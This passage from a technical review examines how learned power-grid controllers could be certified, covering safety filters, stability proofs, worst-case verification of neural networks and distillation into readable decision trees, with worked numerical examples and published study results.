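| 14 substations | 106,856 (0.009 ms) | 127,823 (0.032 ms) | Greedy: 127,823 (0.19 ms) |
| 36 substations | 120,541 (4.1 ms) | 149,963 (0.92 ms) | Greedy: 158,549 (184 ms) |
| Modified 118-node grid | 23,831 (18 ms) | 84,644 (32 ms) | LJN: 137,421 (81 ms) |

Each grid had five test runs of one simulated week. On the smallest grid, the new method lasted the full week in every run. On the largest, where a simulated opponent also disconnects lines, it lasted an average of 435 five-minute steps, or about 36 hours. LJN lasted 718 steps, or about 60 hours, and PPO lasted about nine hours. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of LJN's lead over their method to its limit of one switching action at a time, since the benchmark permits several.

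The greedy search takes 184 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an operator who decides every five minutes. Speed matters more once the check includes N-1, because repeating the search for the loss of each of 1,000 components would take about three minutes at the same rate.

However, the Gibbs prior does not rule out unsafe actions. If τ is 0.1 and the shortlist contains two actions with predicted loadings of 90% and 110%, the prior alone still gives the overloading action a probability of about 12%. The neural network that predicts the loadings can also be wrong. The method would work better as a fast way to find promising actions, with an ordinary power-flow simulation checking the chosen one before any breaker moves.

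### When the model is wrong

A filter can reject only the actions that its model predicts are unsafe. In the two-line example, it allowed a 20 MW shift because its model predicted that losing line B would move half of B's flow to line A. If another line were out for maintenance, the true share might be 70%. A filter whose network model did not include that outage would still approve the shift, and losing B would then put 72.5 + 0.7 × 55 = 111 MW on A.

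Simplifications made for speed can have the same effect. Shamseldein's frequency check treats all the generators as one large machine, so it cannot detect one part of the grid swinging against another, as happened before the Iberian blackout. The barrier-function filter in Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), *Power System CBFs*, uses a much fuller model that includes voltages, but its theory does not cover equipment that abruptly hits an internal limit. The Californian inverters that paused during the Blue Cut fire behaved roughly that way.

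The usual safeguard is to keep a safety margin and continually compare predictions with measurements, handing over to a simpler controller if they diverge. This works for gradual errors but less well for a protection setting that nobody recorded correctly, because predictions and measurements may agree until the equipment trips.

### Bad or late measurements

Barrier functions are particularly sensitive to measurement error because they use the rate of change as well as the value. If noise adds a difference of 0.001 Hz between two frequency readings taken 10 milliseconds apart, the estimated rate is wrong by 0.1 Hz per second. That error is larger than the fastest rate of fall the filter allowed in the battery example. Smoothing the signal reduces the noise but adds delay. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* therefore recommends designing the frequency measurement, the rate estimate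 and the filter together.

A filter that reacts too slowly can also let the frequency leave its permitted band. In simulations by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, the frequency stayed within the band while the filter's time constant, a measure of how slowly it reacts, was below about 12 milliseconds. Above that, violations appeared and grew, sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design.

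They also derive a bound on how far the frequency could stray for a given measurement error and reaction time. An engineer could use it to set the filter's limits stricter than the real ones. This requires the measurement error to be bounded, but a frozen reading like those in Ohio in 2003 can be wrong by any amount. So a filter also needs a way to recognise stale data, preferably with a sensor that the policy does not use.

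### When no safe action exists

The batteries in the frequency example had to supply 200 MW. If they can supply only 150 MW, no permitted action meets the condition, and the filter can at best order all 150 MW. The frequency then falls by 0.07 Hz a second instead of 0.06. The shortage grows as the frequency approaches the limit. At the limit, the batteries would have to cover the full 500 MW unless governors had already made up part of it. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese limited the power of their inverters, the frequency at one of them left the band.

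Many filters include slack, which lets them break a constraint at a heavy penalty when they cannot satisfy it. Albustami and colleagues tested such a filter on a 39-node network whose voltages were supposed to stay within 5% of nominal. When demand rose by 15% in one second, the filter reduced the worst violation by a factor of 5.6 on their safety measure. It raised the lowest voltage from about 0.84 to about 0.92 of nominal, still below the limit of 0.95. When demand rose by 20% over two seconds, the unfiltered simulation collapsed after 2.61 seconds. The filtered simulation did not collapse, although its voltage also left the permitted range.

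A filter that prevents a collapse is valuable even when it can't find a perfect answer, and stopping would be worse. But Albustami and colleagues distinguish preventing a collapse from keeping voltage within limits. The remedy lies mostly outside the software, because someone has to keep enough battery power, spare generation or demand that can be cut available for the filter to use.

### Dead ends

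A filter that checks only the next step can approve a series of actions that eventually leaves no safe option. Suppose a town has a single 100 MW line and a battery holding 30 MWh. Demand will reach 120 MW for an hour in the evening, so the battery must supply 20 MWh. At noon the policy starts selling the battery's energy because prices are high. The filter approves every five-minute step because the line is not near its limit. By evening the battery is empty, and no available action can meet demand without overloading the line.

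Malik lists one-step prediction as a limitation and proposes predicting several steps ahead. This helps if the filter predicts as far as the evening, but the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step. Another approach is to approve an action only if a known backup plan would still work afterwards. For the town, that could be as simple as keeping the battery at or above 20 MWh until the peak.

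In theory, barrier functions rule out dead ends, because h is a valid barrier function only if an acceptable action exists everywhere in the safe region. For the car heading for the wall, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance meets this condition, but the distance to the wall alone does not. Finding an equivalent function for a large grid is hard, and an engineer who sets h to the distance from a voltage or frequency limit may not have found one.

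### Too much caution

All these remedies make a filter stricter. If the operator reserves 10% of line A's capacity to allow for errors in the model, the working limit becomes 90 MW. Losing B would already put 90 MW on line A before the policy did anything, so the filter would block any shift towards the cheap power station.

A fixed limit can also be stricter than the operating rules, which permit a short overload when the operator has a remedy ready. If line A had a short-term rating of 115 MW, a human operator with a remedy ready could properly accept 110 MW after a trip, but a filter that tests only against 100 MW would reject it. Adding short-term ratings to the filter would fix this, but the filter would then have to check that the remedy is still available.

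Too much caution can also be unsafe, as the 114% loading in Malik's outage test suggests. A filter that searches for the nearest safe action is generally better than one that can only reject unsafe actions, as long as the search finishes in time.

### What a certifier would have to examine

A filter shifts much of the certifier's work away from the neural network. The filter is usually ordinary software with a written specification, so reviewers can trace its requirements and test them in line with functional-safety standards. Its model is harder to check. The certifier needs to know who updates the model when a line goes out of service, which contingencies it includes, where its line ratings come from, and how its predictions have compared with real events. The certifier also needs to see what the filter does when data is missing or when it finds no safe action. Even with these checks, the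 filter would not be a certified protection system, and relays would still have to operate independently beneath it.

A filter's computing time needs to be measured in the worst case. Albustami and colleagues gave their filter 20 milliseconds per step. In the severe voltage test, it averaged 15 milliseconds, but its slowest step took 87. The slow steps came while the voltage was changing in complicated ways, which is when a late answer matters most. They accept this for a supervisory role and note that strict real-time use would need a faster method or a rule for holding the previous command. They also checked the grid and filter together by calculating every state the two could reach, but obtained guarantees only for mild disturbances. For a 140-node network, the preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical time.

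Retraining is easier to handle with a filter, because new policy weights do not change the filter or its model. A reliability coordinator could reasonably examine the filter thoroughly once and then review each new version of the policy more lightly. Some review would still be needed, because the policy determines how often the filter has to act, much as the gas-station optimiser determined how often the shut-off had to act.

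Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in every 1,000. Malik's flat policy averaged 23.6 vetoes per run, so an unsafe action would get through about once in 42 runs. Each run has 200 five-minute steps, which makes that about once a month under constant stress. The same filter would let one through about every seven and a half years with the hierarchical policy, which averaged 0.25 vetoes per run. A utility that retrained its policy would therefore need to compare veto counts before and after, and treat a sharp rise as a reason to go back to the old version.

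## What can be proved about a learned controller before it is switched on?

A safety filter checks each action while the controller runs, but engineers can also prove some properties of a controller in advance. They can restrict its design so that training produces only stable controllers, or train a neural network freely and then calculate the worst output it could give. None of the binding grid rules described earlier requires such a proof, and all the results below come from simulations.

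### The swing equation

Proofs about frequency usually start from the swing equation, which describes how generators speed up and slow down. If a whole grid behaves like one large machine, a simple version is

M × dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω).

Here ω is the frequency's deviation from its nominal value and M is the inertia. The power imbalance p is negative during a shortfall. The damping term Dω arises partly because motors draw less power as they slow down. The controller's response u(ω) is positive when it takes power out of the grid and negative when it feeds power in.

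In the earlier battery example, each 100 MW of shortfall made the frequency fall by 0.02 Hz a second, so M is 5,000 MW for each hertz per second. Let D be 500 MW per hertz, and suppose a power station trips and leaves a shortfall of 500 MW. With a droop response of 2,000 MW per hertz, the frequency stops changing when

−500 − 500ω − 2,000ω = 0,

which gives ω = −0.2 Hz, or 59.8 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. This resting point, ω*, is an equilibrium. It is stable if the frequency returns to it after a small disturbance.

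A Lyapunov function can prove stability without anyone having to solve the equation. It is a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and always falling, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. For this grid, one choice is

V = ½M(ω − ω*)².

At the equilibrium, p equals Dω* + u(ω*). Substituting that into the swing equation gives

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

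The first term is negative whenever the frequency differs from ω*. The second is never positive if u is monotone, meaning that it never decreases as ω increases, because its two bracketed factors then never have opposite signs. V therefore keeps falling and the frequency approaches ω* for any such u.

A response that always opposes the deviation is enough when there is no lasting imbalance, but not during a shortfall. Suppose a controller supplies 600 MW at −0.1 Hz but only 100 MW at −0.4 Hz and below. Its response always opposes the deviation, and after the 500 MW loss the frequency would normally settle a little above −0.1 Hz. But if a second disturbance briefly lowers the frequency to −0.4 Hz, damping covers 200 MW of the shortfall and the controller covers 100 MW. The remaining 200 MW shortfall lowers the frequency further, to a second equilibrium at −0.8 Hz. A monotone response rules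 this out because it allows only one equilibrium.

### A network that can learn only stable responses

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) extended this argument to a grid of many generators. Each controller measures only the frequency at its own location. The grid has a stable equilibrium if every controller's response is monotone and zero at zero deviation, provided the voltage waves at connected points stay within 90 degrees of each other. The result does not depend on the grid's inertia or layout, so an engineer can apply it without knowing either exactly.

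The neural network has the monotone condition built in. Each neuron outputs zero until the frequency deviation passes a breakpoint, after which its output rises or falls in a straight line. The neurons' outputs add up to a curve made of straight pieces. Training can move the breakpoints and change the slope of each piece, but the code keeps every slope at zero or above.

For example, training might choose a slope of 500 MW per hertz up to 0.05 Hz, 3,000 from there to 0.1 Hz, and 1,000 beyond that. At a deviation of 0.12 Hz the response is

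0.05 × 500 + 0.05 × 3,000 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 195 MW.

Different training runs would give different curves, but none would ever decrease. Capping the curve at the equipment's maximum power keeps it monotone.

Retraining cannot break this guarantee, so a certification reviewer could check the slope-enforcing code once, then concentrate on how well each new version performs. However, a curve with three different slopes would not meet the EU's requirement for a proportional response.

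Cui and colleagues tested their controllers on a standard New England network with 39 nodes and ten generators. They scored each controller on the largest frequency deviation plus a small penalty for control effort. On average, the learned controllers scored about 11% better than linear droop with optimised slopes. After a sudden rise in demand, the largest deviation was about the same with both, but the learned controllers used much less power.

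They also trained a network without the monotone condition. Its training score levelled off normally, but in simulation the frequency swings kept growing. Training had covered only two seconds at a time from a limited set of starting points, so a certifier who relied on the training record would have approved an unstable controller.

### Later results for frequency and voltage

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applied monotone networks to the slower control that returns the frequency to nominal. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a controller that also shares the work among generators at the lowest total cost. On the same 39-node network, it restored the frequency in 4.4 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for a linear version of the same design. The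 largest deviation was about 6% smaller and the control cost 8% lower. These figures come from one pattern of disturbance, a sudden change at five nodes.

In a similar theory for voltage control on local distribution networks, a controller should absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports that learned controllers with a stability guarantee outperformed both linear controllers and unconstrained neural networks.

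Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relaxed the requirement that each controller be monotone in its own voltage. They require instead that the controllers oppose voltage changes as a group, which lets each one also respond to its neighbours' voltages. They tested this on a 49-node model of the University of California, San Diego campus grid, with 13 solar plants controlling voltage, using a day of data left out of training.

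| Control | Reduction in the cost of voltage deviations and losses |
|---|---|
| Learned, no communication | 67.5% |
| Learned, every plant sees all 13 voltages | 70.6% |
| Central optimiser with full information | 80.8% |

The baseline had no voltage control, so the comparison does not show how much learning adds to a good fixed rule. Communication added only about three percentage points. An operator might reasonably forgo that gain to avoid relying on a data link that could fail.

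Designers can also build in stability without a monotone shape. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to make wind turbines release some of the energy in their spinning rotors when the frequency falls. The network learned to copy near-optimal responses to many disturbances, which had been calculated offline. During training, a second calculation adjusted the network until a Lyapunov function of a fixed mathematical form existed for it.

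In an earlier step of the same work, a simple linear controller trained to copy one optimal response kept the first dip in frequency within the limit but then caused growing swings. Adding a stability condition made the swings die out.

Kamal and colleagues tested their neural network controller on a simulated 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a 0.75 MW disturbance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it, the limit they had set. But the stability proof does not guarantee that the frequency will stay above this limit. In the simplified model used for the design, it fell slightly below the limit in some runs because the network did not copy the optimal responses perfectly. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit, which would probably help, but the limit would still be unproven.

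### Checking a finished network

A neural network with many inputs usually has no convenient shape like the monotone curve, but engineers can still analyse it after training. They choose a range for each input and calculate bounds that the outputs cannot exceed while every input stays within its range.

Suppose a small network reads how far demand is above a baseline, x, which can be anything from 0 to 100 MW, and sets a generator's output. It has two neurons:

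h₁ = max(0, x − 20)
h₂ = max(0, x − 60)
output = 50 + h₁ − h₂.

The generator's limit is 100 MW. The quickest check uses intervals. The first neuron, h₁, lies between 0 and 80 and the second, h₂, lies between 0 and 40, so the output lies between 50 − 40 = 10 MW and 50 + 80 = 130 MW. This does not prove that the output stays within the limit. The 130 MW bound combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which can never occur together because both depend on the same x.

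A better method keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with a straight line. Between 0 and 100 MW, h₁ is never above 0.8x and h₂ is never below 0.8(x − 60). So the output is at most

50 + 0.8x − 0.8(x − 60) = 98 MW,

and the generator is safe for every possible demand in the box.

If the limit were 95 MW, this bound would be too loose. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem where the second neuron switches on. Below 60 MW the second neuron is off, and the output is at most 50 + 40 = 90 MW. Above 60 MW both neurons are on, x cancels out, and the output is exactly 90 MW. The true maximum is therefore 90 MW. If the limit were 85 MW, the search would return a demand of 60 MW as a counterexample.

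Each neuron can be on or off, so verifying a network with 750 neurons could in principle require checking more than 10²²⁵ cases. Verification software avoids most of them by abandoning a branch, or group of cases, as soon as the bound for that branch meets the limit. It may still run out of time, in which case the engineer has a valid bound but not the exact worst case.

A bound covers every combination of inputs, which would help a reviewer of the learned remedial action scheme, where there were far too many combinations to check one by one. Unlike the monotone guarantee, the bound applies to only one set of weights, so the owner would have to recalculate it after every retraining.

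### Worst cases in learned power flow

Most of this work on grids concerns optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator outputs that keep the network within its limits. A neural network can learn to estimate the answer thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but its estimates may violate those limits.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) represented each neuron's on-off state as a 0-or-1 variable and used a standard optimiser to find the largest violation and the demand that causes it. This method is exact but slow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) translated such problems for faster, general-purpose verification software, and *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) aimed at larger grids.

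Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) report the largest detailed results in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They verified neural networks for grids of 57 to 793 nodes, with each demand anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They also added the bounds to the training objective, so training reduced the worst case as well as the average error. The table shows how far voltages could go outside their limits, as a fraction of nominal voltage, for neural networks that predict the voltage at every node.

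| Grid nodes | Hidden neurons | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, worst-case training | Worst in 5,000 samples, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 300 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 300 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 450 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 750 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large, and on the biggest grid it lengthened training only from about 20 hours to 28. But "verified" here means only that the bound is proven, and voltages could still go outside their limits. A possible violation of 0.35 is far too much for an operator to accept, since it is more than twice the whole range that most of continental Europe permits on its highest-voltage lines. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may need to come down before widespread use.

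The real worst case on the 793-node grid lies between 0.05, the largest value found by sampling, and the proven upper bound of 0.35. Each large-grid search ran for up to five minutes, and more time might narrow the gap. The bound on line overloads fell to zero on the smallest grid but was still more than 2, in the study's normalised units, on the largest.

Neural networks that predict only generator settings need a conventional solver to work out the line flows, and verification software cannot analyze that solver. Predicting every voltage removes the need for the solver and makes the network easier to verify, but the predicted voltages do not match the demand exactly. On the 793-node grid, the worst-case-trained network matched individual loads to only about 85% for real power and 72% for reactive power. Its bounds therefore apply to a grid somewhat different from the operator's. They also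 cover only one arrangement of lines, so they do not establish N-1 security.

Exact answers are still limited to much smaller problems. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* uses the simplified DC calculation to find the largest correction that a neural network's output could need. The solver found the exact answer for grids of 3 and 14 nodes. At 37 nodes, the gap between its proven bound and the worst example it found was still at least 55%.

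Engineers can apply the same software to a security classifier, a network that labels grid conditions as secure or insecure. If a positive score means "secure" and the highest possible score over a box of dangerous conditions is below zero, the classifier can never label any of them secure. Someone still has to show by other means that every condition in the box is dangerous. Topology control has had less attention, though *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) looks for the largest loss of supply that a learned switching decision could cause.

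### Neural certificates

A bound on one output does not prove that a controller is stable, because each action changes what the controller measures next. A Lyapunov function, V, can prove stability, but it may be impossible to write one by hand for a large grid with neural controllers. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) separates such a proof into a rule, such as "V must always fall", and a certificate, the function that satisfies it.

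Training usually alternates between two programs. One proposes a function, and the other searches for a grid state where the function breaks the rule. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the search proves that none is left.

The search is the difficult part. One approach checks a mesh of points and bounds how much the function can change between them. If V falls at a rate of at least 0.5 at every mesh point, that rate changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.04 of a mesh point, then V falls at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 everywhere. The rate approaches zero near the equilibrium, so that area needs a separate argument. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) uses this method for railway power networks that were too large for the usual counterexample search. But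 the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with 4 variables needs 100 million points and one with 20 needs 10⁴⁰.

ARIA hopes to use neural certificates. Ammann argues that finding a closed-form proof, one written as explicit formulas, that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. A certificate is compact and much easier to check than to find, so AI can do the search.

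That argument is sound, but a check that takes less computation can still take a lot. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. One bad state is enough to reject a certificate, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. The paper's verifier divides the network's input space into regions where the network is linear and checks them in parallel. It lists those regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and it proved stability for some systems that other verifiers could not handle.

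Some researchers accept a proof that covers only part of the operating range. In *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026), a neural certificate guarantees that a group of inverters recovers from any state inside a core region. Outside that region, a statistical model trained on detailed simulations gives only a probability of recovery. A certifier could, for example, let the controller act alone only in the core region.

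### When the grid model leaves something out

Like the DC power-flow simulations described earlier, Cui and colleagues' proof assumes constant voltage and leaves out reactive power. It therefore doesn't cover voltage failures like the Iberian blackout, and a controller could have met every condition in the proof that day.

Cui and colleagues describe every state that meets the 90-degree condition as a safe starting point, which seems too generous. A machine that starts with a large enough frequency deviation can swing past 90 degrees before it slows down, and the proof then no longer applies. Yu and colleagues prove stability from any starting point, but only because their model is linear. In that model, the power that a line carries keeps rising as the angle grows. In reality, it peaks at 90 degrees and then falls, which is how generators lose step with each other.

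Neighbouring equipment can also break the monotone condition. A relay that disconnects a generator at low frequency removes power when the grid is already short of it. Even if every learned controller satisfies the theorem's conditions, a few hundred such relays acting together could create the second resting point from the earlier example.

### Delays, saturation and unexpected disturbances

The monotone condition puts no upper limit on how steep a response may be, which is safe only if the controller reacts instantly. If a linear response of k megawatts per hertz arrives τ seconds late, and damping is negligible, the one-machine grid is stable only when

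k × τ < 1.57 × M.

With M at 5,000, a response of 2,000 MW per hertz remains stable with a delay of almost four seconds. A response of 50,000 MW per hertz, or 500 MW for each 0.01 Hz, becomes unstable once the delay reaches about 0.16 seconds. An inverter that measures its own frequency could probably respond quickly enough, but a control centre that collects readings every few seconds could not. Training might well produce a steep response if the simulator has no delay.

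Yuan and colleagues' controllers adjust reactive power in steps, and the proof requires smaller steps when the response is steeper. They also prove that limited measurement errors cause only limited deviations. In their tests, random voltage errors of 1% raised the cost by less than half a percent. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends neural certificates to connected systems with delays.

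Designs that rely on communication also require the assumption that data links work. The central controller in *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) needs the frequency and voltage angle of every inverter it controls, and a lost link removes some of that information.

Saturation, where equipment reaches its maximum output, can leave a proof intact but make it much less useful. If the batteries in the one-machine grid can supply only 150 MW of the 500 MW shortfall, the frequency settles at

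−350 ÷ 500 = −0.7 Hz.

That equilibrium is stable, as the theorem guarantees, but it is at 59.3 Hz, where many operators would already be cutting off customers. Batteries also run down, and wind turbines that have given up energy from their rotors need to get it back. A response that depends only on frequency accounts for neither.

The range of disturbances is easier to see, because someone has to specify it. Giraud and colleagues' bounds apply when every demand is between 60% and 100% of nominal. If rooftop solar pushes one town's net demand down to 50% on a sunny spring day, the neural network still produces an output, but the bounds no longer apply to it.

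A controller can still work when an assumption in its proof does not hold. Cui and colleagues tested theirs with a more detailed generator model than the proof used, Yuan and colleagues used full power-flow equations, and Kamal and colleagues simulated the electrical equipment in detail. The controllers kept working in all three cases. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a limited number of test runs, and the proofs were supposed to reduce reliance on such tests.

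## Does an interpretable controller make certification easier?

Filters and proofs allow a certifier to accept a policy that nobody can read. An interpretable policy, such as a small decision tree, is simple enough that the certifier can read it and check its logic directly, as with a hand-written remedial action scheme. No binding grid rule requires a learned controller to be readable. The EU AI Act requires that people can understand the limits of a high-risk system, but good documentation might meet this requirement even if the system is opaque.

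### Who would read the policy, and when

Before approval, a reviewer needs to read the whole policy, because a mistake could be anywhere in it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the action to take. A tree with 100 leaves would sort the 10²⁰ input combinations of the earlier remedial action scheme into 100 groups, with one action for each. The reviewer can go through every leaf, or write a short program to check whether any leaf opens one line while its neighbour is out of service.

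A small decision tree fits functional-safety practice better than a neural network. It consists of threshold tests, so a gas company could probably program it in the restricted languages that safety logic solvers use. The company would still have to justify each threshold against a written requirement.

An operator who has to approve a switching action may have five minutes to decide, and needs to know only why the controller proposes this action now. If the controller is a decision tree, the reason is a single path from the first test to a leaf. If the controller acts within a second, the operator can only read the reason afterwards.

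Investigators have more time, usually 120 days for a remedial action scheme. Good records give them much of what they need. If the utility logged every input and kept the exact version of a deterministic neural network, investigators can rerun it and get the same output. But they also have to decide whether the scheme "responded as designed", and a decision tree gives them a written design to compare with the event. An ERCOT presentation on AI lists "reproducible", "traceable" and "interpretable" as separate requirements, with regulatory compliance and legal disputes among the reasons. A utility could meet the first two with good logs and an opaque policy.

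### Readable models and added explanations

Software can also produce explanations for a neural network that remains opaque. Feature attribution, a common method, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose a network scores the need to switch a substation at 0.9, when its average score is 0.4. The widely used SHAP method might attribute 0.35 of the difference to loading on line A, 0.10 to temperature and 0.05 to wind.

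SHAP scores can show an operator that line loading mattered most to a neural network's recommendation. They do not show how far the loading would have to fall before the network recommended something else, whereas a decision tree would show that threshold. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested SHAP scores with 159 people who judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct. The scores influenced their decisions, but the classifier's confidence score still mattered.

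Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should use models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin expects attempts to explain opaque models to perpetuate bad practice and possibly cause catastrophic harm. For a grid, the most persuasive reason is that an explanation is itself a simpler model of the neural network. If it matched the network in every case, the utility could install it instead. Otherwise, nobody can be sure that it will match in an emergency, when somebody needs it.

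The main objection is that a readable model may perform worse. Most decision trees test one measurement at a time, which makes some simple rules hard to represent. Suppose lines A and B can each carry 100 MW but must not carry more than 150 MW together. A tree given only the two separate flows has to approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase of about ten steps to stay within 5 MW of it. An engineer could add the combined flow as an input, but would have to know beforehand that it matters.

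Some neural network controllers are also readable. Cui and colleagues' frequency controller, for example, has only one input, so an engineer can plot its entire policy as a single curve.

Added explanations can be good enough when somebody will check the result physically. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes showing a dashboard of detected anomalies to five operators from a coal-fired power station in Boxberg, Germany. All five gave the highest helpfulness rating to a chart of how much each sensor contributed to an anomaly, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look. If the chart were misleading, the colleague would usually just make an unnecessary trip. The ratings did not measure whether the operators found faults faster. The operators also agreed that the AI should alert them but never intervene by itself.

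### Turning a neural network into a tree

Training a good tree directly by trial and error is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour. They call this policy distillation. The best-known method for trees, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a neural network, the teacher, by reinforcement learning. It should also estimate the total reward that would follow each possible action.
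2. Run the teacher in simulation and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
3. Fit a tree, the student, to those records. Standard software does this by repeatedly choosing the threshold test that best separates the actions.
4. Let the tree control the simulated grid by itself.
5. Look up what the teacher would have done in the states the tree reached, add those examples to the data, and fit a new tree.
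6. Repeat the last two steps, then keep the tree that performed best.

Running the tree matters because its errors change the grid conditions it must handle next. If it departs from the teacher in one step out of 100, it will do so about three times in a day of 288 five-minute steps. Each departure can put the grid in a condition that the teacher never encountered and the original records don't cover.

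An older method called DAgger also adds data in this way, but it treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally important. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

weight = expected reward under the teacher − expected reward after the worst action.

Suppose the teacher's expected score is 100 points on both a quiet night and a stressed afternoon. The worst action would reduce it to 98 on the quiet night, but to 10 on the stressed afternoon because it would trip a line. The weights are the differences, 2 and 90, so the stressed state appears 45 times as often in the tree's training data. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't offer the best available trade-off between size and performance.

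VIPER's weights come from the teacher's estimates. If those estimates wrongly rate an emergency as harmless, VIPER will give it little weight, and the tree will copy whatever the teacher does there.

### A distilled controller for a 14-substation grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) used a shorter version of this process in the Grid2Op simulator. The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 loads, and the controller chooses among 219 switching actions. The teacher is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained with the standard PPO algorithm for 200,000 steps.

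They then ran the teacher and saved only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they recorded three actions sampled from the teacher's probabilities. They fitted two students to this data: a tree with at most 100 leaves, and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. They collected the data once and did not add states that the students reached by themselves.

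The test used 100 simulated runs that none of the controllers had trained on, each lasting up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Runs that lasted one week | Runs that lasted three weeks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,584 | 26 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural teacher | 3,884 | 72 | 37 | 4,530 |
| Single tree | 4,728 | 85 | 59 | 5,584 |
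| Random forest | 4,728 | 85 | 59 | 5,581 |

The single tree survived about 22% longer than its teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this may be because the teacher's choices were still partly random after training, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They also suggest that learning only from stressed states may have helped the tree. They did not report testing the teacher with its most likely action chosen every time, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

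The task was also simpler than its 219 actions suggest. The teacher mostly chose one of two actions, each of which rearranges one substation. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and leads to the more common of the two. A hand-written rule that used only those two actions might have done nearly as well and would be even easier to certify, but the study does not include that comparison.

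Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the students as needing much less computation than the teacher, but their timings don't show this clearly. Dividing total running time by the number of steps gives about 3.1 milliseconds a step for the teacher and 3.0 for the tree, probably because the grid simulation took most of the time. Either would be fast enough for a decision every five minutes.

The tree chose the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, and one of the teacher's three most likely actions in 99.9%. The forest's figures were lower, at 63.3% and 93.8%, but it kept the grid running just as long as the tree did. Agreement with the teacher was therefore a poor guide to how well a student would control the grid.

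Even the better controllers often failed. The tree lost the grid before the end of the third week in 41 of 100 runs, including 15 in the first week. Dmitruka and Freivalds show three runs in detail. In one, all four controllers failed at about the same time. In another, the tree kept the grid going for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which does not show up in the reward and survival figures. They do not report separately how the tree did in rare emergencies, and their tests included no attacks or deliberate line disconnections. They reasonably conclude only that the tree is a candidate that would still need action filters, contingency checks and a conservative fallback.

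The tree also makes its decisions differently from the network it copied. The network's most important input was the loading on one line, while the tree's was which busbar a particular piece of equipment was connected to. If a utility installed the network and gave operators the tree as an explanation of it, the operators would read about busbars while the network responded mainly to line loading. The tree is therefore worth reading only if it is the policy that controls the grid.

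Operators think about switching in terms of busbars, so a decision tree based mostly on how the busbars are arranged may suit them. But the same arrangement can occur on a mild morning and during a heatwave, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such a tree may not generalize to different electrical conditions.

### What a reviewer can learn from a small tree

Consider an invented city with two lines, A and B, each able to carry 100 MW, and a 30 MW battery. A distilled controller applies this tree every five minutes:

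- Is line A carrying more than 95 MW?
  - **No:** leave the switches alone and keep the battery idle.
  - **Yes:** is line B in service and carrying less than 70 MW?
    - **Yes:** switch a substation to move 20 MW from line A to line B.
    - **No:** discharge the battery at 30 MW.

A reviewer can establish from this in a few minutes that the controller has only three responses and never moves power onto a line that is out of service. The reviewer can also establish that line B will end up below 90 MW if the switching moves 20 MW as intended.

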